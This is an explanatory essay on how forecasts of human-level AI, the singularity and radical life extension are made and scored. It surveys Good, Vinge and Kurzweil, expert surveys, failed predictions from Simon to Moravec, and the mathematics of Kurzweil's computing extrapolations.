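# Forecasts that transformative AI and radical life extension are close: how they are made and how they have fared

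## What do these forecasts predict, and how can they be checked?

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence and radical life extension are claims, usually with a date attached, that technology will soon transform human life. They include predictions that machines will match or surpass human intelligence, that progress will become too fast to follow, and that medicine will add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Researchers, inventors and science-fiction writers have made such claims since the middle of the twentieth century. Most of them extend the curve of a quantity that has risen steadily, often the computing power that a dollar buys, to find the year in which it will cross some threshold.

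For decades, only a minority took an interest in these forecasts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that human-level AI was "far-fetched speculation" ten years ago and that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within the next ten. Expert forecasts have also moved from mid-century towards the near term in about five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). How much to trust the new dates depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were, and to check those we must first decide what would have counted as their coming true.

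### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when dividing by zero. Writers on technology have borrowed the word, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings they give it. Three of these dominate, and each originated with a different author.

The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because that includes designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This argument gives a reason to think that machines could improve on themselves, but none to think that the improvements would gather speed.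 Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), stated the missing condition by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which Good's definition does not require. If each triggers only 0.9 of one, a first improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, it continues until some physical limit stops it.

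Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more concerned with what people can know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, we can no more anticipate the results than an animal can anticipate the results of human actions. Vinge thought such minds could arise in several ways, including through large computer networks, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. On this view, people can try to forecast when superhuman intelligence will arrive, but not what will happen afterward.

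In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, culminating in the merger of human thought and technology. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts more concretely that around 2045 people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He states in both books that the word "Singularity" is a figure of speech and that rates of change will stay finite.

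The mild forms of these ideas are compatible, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong forms contradict one another. Extending the present trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after they arrive. It also contradicts Good's claim, since machines doing the research would make progress faster than the trend.

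The differences matter just as much when checking the forecasts. If machines were rapidly designing their own successors but nobody had a brain connected to the cloud, Good's forecast would have come true and Kurzweil's would not yet have. *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That criticism is fair to his 2005 wording but less fair to his prediction of virtual neurons, since it will be possible to check whether they exist.

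### Human-level and transformative AI

Plainer terms are a little better. Human-level AI is AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work people can do. But authors define the threshold differently. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. The survey of researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used a much stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave that an even chance by 2047. The same survey also asked about the full automation of labour, which depends on economic deployment as well as ability. The even-odds date for that was 2116, sixty-nine years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

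Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This use of the term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which adopted it in 2016. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultants already spoke of AI "transforming" business in the 2010s, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution.

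LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that the term is defined by effects, whereas "AGI" and "superintelligence" are defined by abilities. A machine might pass every test of human-level ability while law, cost or habit kept the economy much as it was. Narrower systems might also remake the economy without matching a person at everything. Because effects take time to show, a forecast of transformative AI may stay unsettled for years after the machine exists.

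### Three growth curves

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by a constant percentage, so its doubling time never changes. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts nearly exponential, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. In the table, all three start at 1 and double in the first ten years, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

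| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 40 | 16.0 | – | 14.4 |
| 60 | 64.0 | – | 40.7 |
| 100 | 1,024.0 | – | 92.0 |

The hyperbola doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so fits infinitely many doublings into twenty years. After that, its formula gives no meaningful value. The exponential and the S-curve agree to one decimal place throughout those twenty years, so nobody measuring them then could tell them apart. By year 100 they differ by a factor of eleven. The S-curve's inflection point, where its absolute growth starts to slow, is at half its ceiling, which it reaches here in year 65.

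Sandberg explains the difference mathematically. Suppose the stock of knowledge, *X*, grows at the rate d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly greater than 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date (the hyperbola in the table has φ = 2). The equation for the S-curve includes a ceiling, *K*: d*X*/d*t* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *r* is a constant. As *X* nears *K*, the term *K* − *X* shrinks and growth slows towards zero.

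Hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. A hyperbola may describe growth well for a long time and then stop applying, and some modellers take the date at which it reaches infinity as a sign that growth will change its pattern sometime before then. Writing about AI, Genewein and colleagues say that only hyperbolic growth produces a true singularity, and that in finite systems friction usually bends the curve into an S shape well before that point. Kurzweil's exponential curve has no special point. His 2005 book describes a "knee of the curve" where growth seems to turn explosive, but the knee is an effect of the graph's scale and moves when the vertical axis is stretched.

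A forecaster who extends a growth curve can be wrong about quantities by a factor of a thousand and still be only a few years out on the date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply growth of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms, and round down. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. If the true rate were fivefold a year, it would grow by a factor of only about ten million in that time, but it would still reach the ten-billion mark in a little over fourteen years. This reasoning makes two large assumptions, that the curve keeps its shape and that the threshold is one that matters.

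### A date, a window or a probability

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) counted as a prediction any falsifiable statement about future AI, meaning one that would lead us to expect something different if it were true than if it were false. Some well-known claims have to be revised before they qualify. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a sentence that a consistent formal system can state but cannot prove. This places no limit on what a machine can do, so it is hard to see what observation would refute it. Armstrong and colleagues drew out a weaker claim that could prove false, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Predictions revised in this way usually rule out less than the originals seemed to.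 Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because a forecast such as "If someone builds cheap, easily copied human-level AI, mass unemployment will follow" cannot be shown false until someone builds it.

The simplest forecast about timing gives a single date, which is easy to remember but hard to score. If Kurzweil's Singularity, due "around 2045", came in 2049, people could disagree about whether he was right. Unless the forecaster states a margin of error in advance, scorers have to choose their own, and admirers will choose a wider one than critics.

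A forecast that gives a range of dates already includes a margin of error. Vinge first wrote that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, then conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty. To avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The fixed end date means the forecast can turn out to be wrong, whereas people can repeat "within thirty years" every year. "Surprised" is still vague, since it could mean a probability of one in five or one in a hundred.

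Surveys generally ask for probabilities by a date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later survey, reported a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the second figure hides much of the uncertainty. Forecasts of this form show uncertainty most clearly, but they are also the hardest to prove wrong. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast that could mean as little as 51%.

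The usual way to check probability forecasts is to score many of them together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, they score 0.01 and 0.25 if it does not happen, and 0.81 and 0.25 if it does. Over dozens of questions, the totals separate good forecasters from bad ones. But the first arrival of human-level AI is a single event, so the scorer has to judge forecasters by their record on smaller events and hope that their skill carries over.

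### Dates that stay, recede or approach

A series of forecasts, from one person or a whole field, also shows a trend. Identifying it requires both the year each forecast named and how many years away that was when the forecaster made it.

Kurzweil named 2045 in 2005 and again in 2024, so his date has gone from forty years away to twenty-one. The date in the survey of AI authors moved earlier. Respondents gave even odds by 2060 when asked in 2022 and by 2047 when asked in 2023, which cut the distance from thirty-eight years to twenty-four. Müller and Bostrom's earlier result does not belong in that series, because they asked different people a different question.

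Fusion power, in the standing joke, is thirty years away and always will be. If that were so, the predicted date would move one year later each year. Turchi (2022), drawing on sixty years in plasma physics, suggested in *Fusion power's future* that the wait has instead grown longer. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and when they were twenty years old, it was twenty years away. On that account, the predicted date moves two years later each year.

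In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) checked the joke that fusion is always decades away against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. Counting from 2022, their fitted curve put fusion 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. The predicted date therefore moved from about 2011 to 2030 and then to 2040, where it stayed. The evidence is rough, because the search was not systematic and Takeda and colleagues counted repetitions of the joke as forecasts, recording "always 50 years away" as fifty years. Takeda also has a stake in fusion as chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*.

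The joke works because the forecast's date never arrives. It doesn't fit forecasts whose dates stay fixed or move earlier, since those dates do arrive and the forecasts can then be checked. Such forecasts may still prove very wrong. A forecaster who never moves a date may have stopped looking at the evidence, and a profession that moves its date by thirteen years in one year has either learned a great deal or had poor grounds for the original date.

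A forecast can be reasonable even if its predicted date keeps receding. Suppose a breakthrough has a constant hazard rate, meaning that each year it has the same chance of happening if it hasn't happened yet, say one in thirty. The average wait is then thirty years, even after fifty years of failure, so "thirty years away" would be the right forecast every time.

A field's forecasts can keep placing its goal twenty years away even if no forecaster changes a date. Suppose one researcher in 1960 predicts success in 1980, another in 1980 predicts it in 2000, and a third in 2000 predicts it in 2020. Each forecast has a fixed date, and each fails. Anyone scoring the record has to follow individual forecasters as well as the field.

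## How often was human-level AI said to be close before 2020?

The seven earliest entries in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, are forecasts by six people: the AI pioneers Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Good and Vinge. One came true about thirty years late, five have missed their deadlines, and one has not reached its deadline yet. The table's dates differ from the catalogue's for three of the forecasts: Simon and Newell's chess forecast, Simon's 1960 forecast and Vinge's forecast.

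| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | 46 years overdue |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist | 2000 | 26 years overdue |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | about 1997 | 29 years overdue |
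| 1970 | Minsky (disputed) | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence | 1978 | 48 years overdue |
| 1988 | Moravec | Computers will have humanlike abilities | about 2010 | 16 years overdue |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence will exist | 2030 | Open |

### The famous forecasts

In November 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, that the journal *Operations Research* printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics valued; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

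Chess is the easiest forecast to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on hardware that had gone through many doublings of power since the talk, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out. No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either, although one eminent reviewer, W. R. Ashby, thought a program was well on the way. He praised a geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that Pappus had published the same proof, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, around 300 AD. AI systems now prove important new theorems, decades after the deadline.

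The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are vaguer. Whether the one about music came true depends on which critics one asks. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in 1957, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. Psychologists heavily criticized the prediction about their field at the time, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, and most psychological theories never took the predicted form.

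Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is the one people quote most. The catalogue dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy and read many of them in the original, traced it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubted that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. That reading is generous, because comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth automating, and Simon had just said machines would be capable of all of them.

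Good's 1965 forecast was one of several. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1970 he predicted about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central estimate had moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, and all of these dates have passed.

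Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. He gave no number of years, but the catalogue lists the forecast as thirty years, which means 1997. Even if today's AI fits his description, it came nearly thirty years after that.

Minsky may never have made the 1970 forecast. In a *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser gives further reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as nearly fit to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael,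 who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later remembered holding that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so dates from 1981. The catalogue lists the forecast without mentioning the dispute.

According to the catalogue, Moravec was "confident" that exponential growth in hardware would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. By the catalogue's account, hardware continued to grow as he expected, but the abilities did not follow. If so, he predicted the growth correctly but was wrong about how much computing power would be enough.

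They also mark Vinge's forecast as false from 2023, thirty years after he made it, although his own outer limit was 2030, which is still four years away.

Failed forecasts continued into the 2000s. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, said he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than fifteen years.

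### The 95 timeline predictions

Seven quotations are too few for statistics. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), found them by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

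Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. Where forecasters gave a range, he took the midpoint, and where they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction, using the median answer. Where forecasters dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unadjusted. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. If "within about 100 years" is treated as a range, its midpoint is fifty years earlier than the date for "in about 100 years", though the two speakers probably meant much the same.

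The resulting dates were widely scattered, and experts often differed by fifty years, but many predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. They concluded that experts added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

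They had expected this from research on expert judgement. Experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but people forecasting the first human-level AI get no feedback. The researchers also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is a large but familiar job, and a manager can estimate how long it will take. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, required insight, and nobody could say when it would happen. Forecasters who use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive are treating it as grind, but few of those in the database gave a reason to think that no new insight was needed.

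The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, in which the label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and explained that the way he had coded the data had been misunderstood. By then Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

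Armstrong then recounted the data for Grace's post, dividing the forecasters by field.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general intelligence were the most optimistic group, but Armstrong thought every group except "others" favoured the period 10 to 25 years ahead. The tendency is weak among ordinary AI researchers, since only about a quarter of their forecasts fall in that fifteen-year period.

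The comparison with failed forecasts has a separate flaw, which *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from Grace's research group AI Impacts, explains with an invented example. In a version of that example, three people forecast human-level AI in 1980, three more in 1990 and three more in 2000, and each time one says it is ten years away, one twenty and one thirty. By the end of 2010 six of the nine forecasts have failed: all three of the ten-year forecasts, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures lean towards short waits because short forecasts expire first. If the failures in a real collection have the same mix of waits as the whole collection, later forecasters must have named shorter waits than earlier ones did. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found is therefore a sign that old and new forecasts differed.

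AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey medians and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and by adding a few forecasts that the search had missed. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting 65 forecasts. Those made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for human-level AI, and the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Only the six from before 1980 stood out, because all of them predicted waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about once in 64 times.

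Similar predicted waits decade after decade might mean that forecasters were ignoring the evidence, but such predictions might also be reasonable if the chance of a breakthrough is about the same every year. The reanalysis doesn't settle which is true, but it weakens the case for dismissing modern forecasts because they resemble the ones that failed.

### How widespread the optimism was

The database can only include forecasts that someone chose to publish. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, gives a different picture. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of those who answered expected human-level AI within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median estimate of fifty years was longer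 than in almost all later surveys, where it was mostly thirty to forty. The survey offered no choices between twenty and fifty years, so some people who chose fifty may have had a figure like thirty-five in mind. Even so, only about a quarter of the respondents were as optimistic as the period is famous for being.

Roughly three in five of these forecasts proved too early, because they expected human-level AI within fifty years of 1972, or by 2022. The rest gave no latest date, so only an early arrival could have proved them wrong.

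AI Impacts also compared public forecasts with survey answers from similar groups. The gap varied a good deal, but the dates given in surveys tended to be roughly a decade later, perhaps because people with a startling view have more reason to publish it.

Muehlhauser found sceptics at the centre of the field as well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said the IBM 704 computer might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory, though he doubted it, and he offered bets on what it would eventually do. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million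 times faster than the IBM 704. Most early papers on AI contained no forecast.

Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, and researchers did not make the same promise in every later boom. The enthusiasm of the 1980s was mainly for expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One such system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of 65 forecasts contains only three of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues against overselling.

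The collection is narrow. Muehlhauser attributed 46 of the 65 forecasts to three sources: five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of the founders of the institute that paid for the search belonged to the mailing-list circle. Searchers who knew other people might have found other forecasts.

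The optimists still had reasons for their confidence. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop said that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction. Armstrong and colleagues judged it a sober document by people who had built some of the first computers and had a long record of turning hard problems into simple models that worked. Computers could already do arithmetic that people needed years of training to do, and nobody yet knew that understanding a sentence would be so much harder. Armstrong and colleagues thought an impartial observer would have had good reason to believe the proposal.

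### Dreyfus and the failure of pessimism

That observer would also have had little reason to believe Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing. His 1965 report for the RAND Corporation described a pattern of early success, bold claims and then unexpected difficulty. In 1960 the geometry program's creator had written that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Machine translation had followed the same pattern, with about $16 million of government money spent in ten years. Newell and Simon's chess program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess" two years before the deadline for a computer to become world champion.

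Dreyfus was right about the deadline. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report weak, but he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus also argued that people rely on a marginal awareness of things they are not attending to, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance of ambiguity, and that no one could program these into a digital computer. He thought progress on tasks that needed them would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example.

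Papert (1968), a mathematician and AI researcher, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an angry memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. Papert's better argument was that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well they could play and on what size of machine. He argued that Dreyfus had watched small computers fail and drawn conclusions about all digital computers, without considering whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

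Simon and Newell were thirty years out on chess, but they were right that a digital computer could do it. Deep Blue was a digital computer, as are the machines that now translate languages and recognise faces. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one running the hand-written symbolic rules of the time. On that reading Dreyfus was largely right, since those rules did not lead to general intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues took his words more literally and concluded that he too had been overconfident, because he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified.

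### What a catalogue leaves out

Collections of failed timelines rarely include claims like Dreyfus's. "Never" and "not on this kind of machine" give no year, so such claims cannot be among the 95. Someone who read only the dated forecasts would think that everyone who was wrong about AI was wrong in the same direction.

Until human-level AI exists, any list of expired forecasts of it will contain only failures. Forecasts for future dates may still prove right, but they can't be judged yet. The number of misses therefore depends on how many people published early dates, and it gives no base rate for how often such forecasts come true. The quotations do show that people with the best credentials available and first-hand knowledge of the machines were confidently wrong by decades, so neither seniority nor confidence is enough reason to accept a date.

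Scoring from quotations is unreliable in other ways. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts this as false because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth is a good argument against his advice, but it doesn't show how well the software reads scans. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) had a similar problem when he tried to score old forecasts in many fields, because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge.

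Putting the same precise questions to a whole group and keeping all the answers works better. Researchers did this in 2016, asking AI experts when machines would reach specific milestones. Of the milestones that Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored, the experts had placed six too early and six too late. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* reports that they underestimated progress in writing text and code and overestimated it in game playing and robotics.

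## How does Kurzweil get from a curve to a date?

Most early forecasters of human-level AI gave little more than a date, but Kurzweil published the calculations behind his. He fits a curve to the computing power that a dollar buys, argues that new kinds of hardware will keep the curve rising, and estimates how much computing a human brain does. He then uses the curve to find the year when a cheap computer will match a brain, and adds a few years for software. He first predicted human-level AI by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and has kept that date while changing some of the figures he uses to reach it.

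### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate also grows exponentially.

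Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart. Gordon Moore, later the chairman of Intel, observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. The chart begins with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, followed by relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then chips. In Kurzweil's account, each of these five technologies followed its own S-curve, and as one slowed, the next took over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it.

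Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns and gives two reasons for it. Engineers use each generation of tools to make the next one, and as a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it. He expresses this in a simple mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. Then d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W*, so both grow exponentially. If knowledge instead accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people buy, and their spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises and the curve becomes a double exponential.

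The model's result depends mostly on the first assumption, which sets φ to exactly 1 in Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, so that each advance makes the next one neither harder nor easier. If advances get harder to find, φ falls below 1 and growth is slower than exponential unless spending makes up the difference. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, arguing that separate innovations multiply each other's effects, but it is an input to the model.

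The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, assumed instead that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. He calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That is too low, because the team did better than his calculation would allow when it built the first AI. If we start from the team's success, the same square law gives successors 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times as intelligent as the team, levelling off at four times, so improvement still stalls, as Naam argued.

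Growth in computing has stopped speeding up. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, described the line on the logarithmic chart as roughly straight, and reported that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Annual doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have made it about 262,000 times as much.

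The physicist Theodore Modis had given a reason to expect this in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that computing performance and price each follow an S-curve. Computing per dollar is the ratio of the two, and a ratio of S-curves can look like a double exponential for a while, but it can also grow more slowly than a simple exponential.

Modis also disputed the stacking of S-curves. Kurzweil accepts that growth has limits but thinks computing will not approach its limits this century. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that a run of small S-curves usually forms part of a larger one, which also flattens. Both views fit the data so far. Computing has moved from one technology to the next four times, which is some evidence that a fifth move will succeed but cannot show how many more there will be.

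### From the brain to 2029 and 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying three numbers: 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each neuron, and 200 calculations a second in each connection. That makes 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, a figure he considered on the high side. His formula for the curve was

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

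This gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000. It reaches the estimate for one brain in 2023 and the estimate for ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, in 2049.

Kurzweil called fast enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence and expected to get the software by copying the brain's design. Brain scans were becoming sharper every year, and he expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan a brain from inside its capillaries. In his 2005 book, he predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate a brain by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, that good software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s, and that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

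Kurzweil therefore reached the date of 2029 by extrapolating two trends, the price of computing and the resolution of brain scans. He had a century of data on the first. For the second, he also had to judge that neuroscientists would turn sharper scans into working models.

Kurzweil chose 2045 differently. In the 2005 book, he calculated that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged that this would be a profound enough change to call the Singularity. The curve itself does not change in 2045. If he had chosen a million times the capacity instead, the date would have been about ten years earlier, at one doubling a year.

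The predicted increase in intelligence has also become smaller, while the date has stayed the same. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". In his 2024 book, the figure is "many millions-fold". If the two phrases measure the same thing, the forecast for 2045 has shrunk by a factor of up to a thousand.

### How far an error moves the date

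If the brain needs *k* times as much computing as Kurzweil thought, computing must double log₂ *k* more times, and the delay is that number multiplied by the doubling time. A tenfold underestimate adds 3.3 doublings, or 4.4 years at sixteen months each.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay if computing doubles every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
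| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 years | 26.6 years | 39.9 years |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is too high, correcting it moves the date earlier by the same amount. As Kurzweil pointed out in 2001, even errors of orders of magnitude shift the date by relatively few years. Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten, but the forecast doesn't require that precision.

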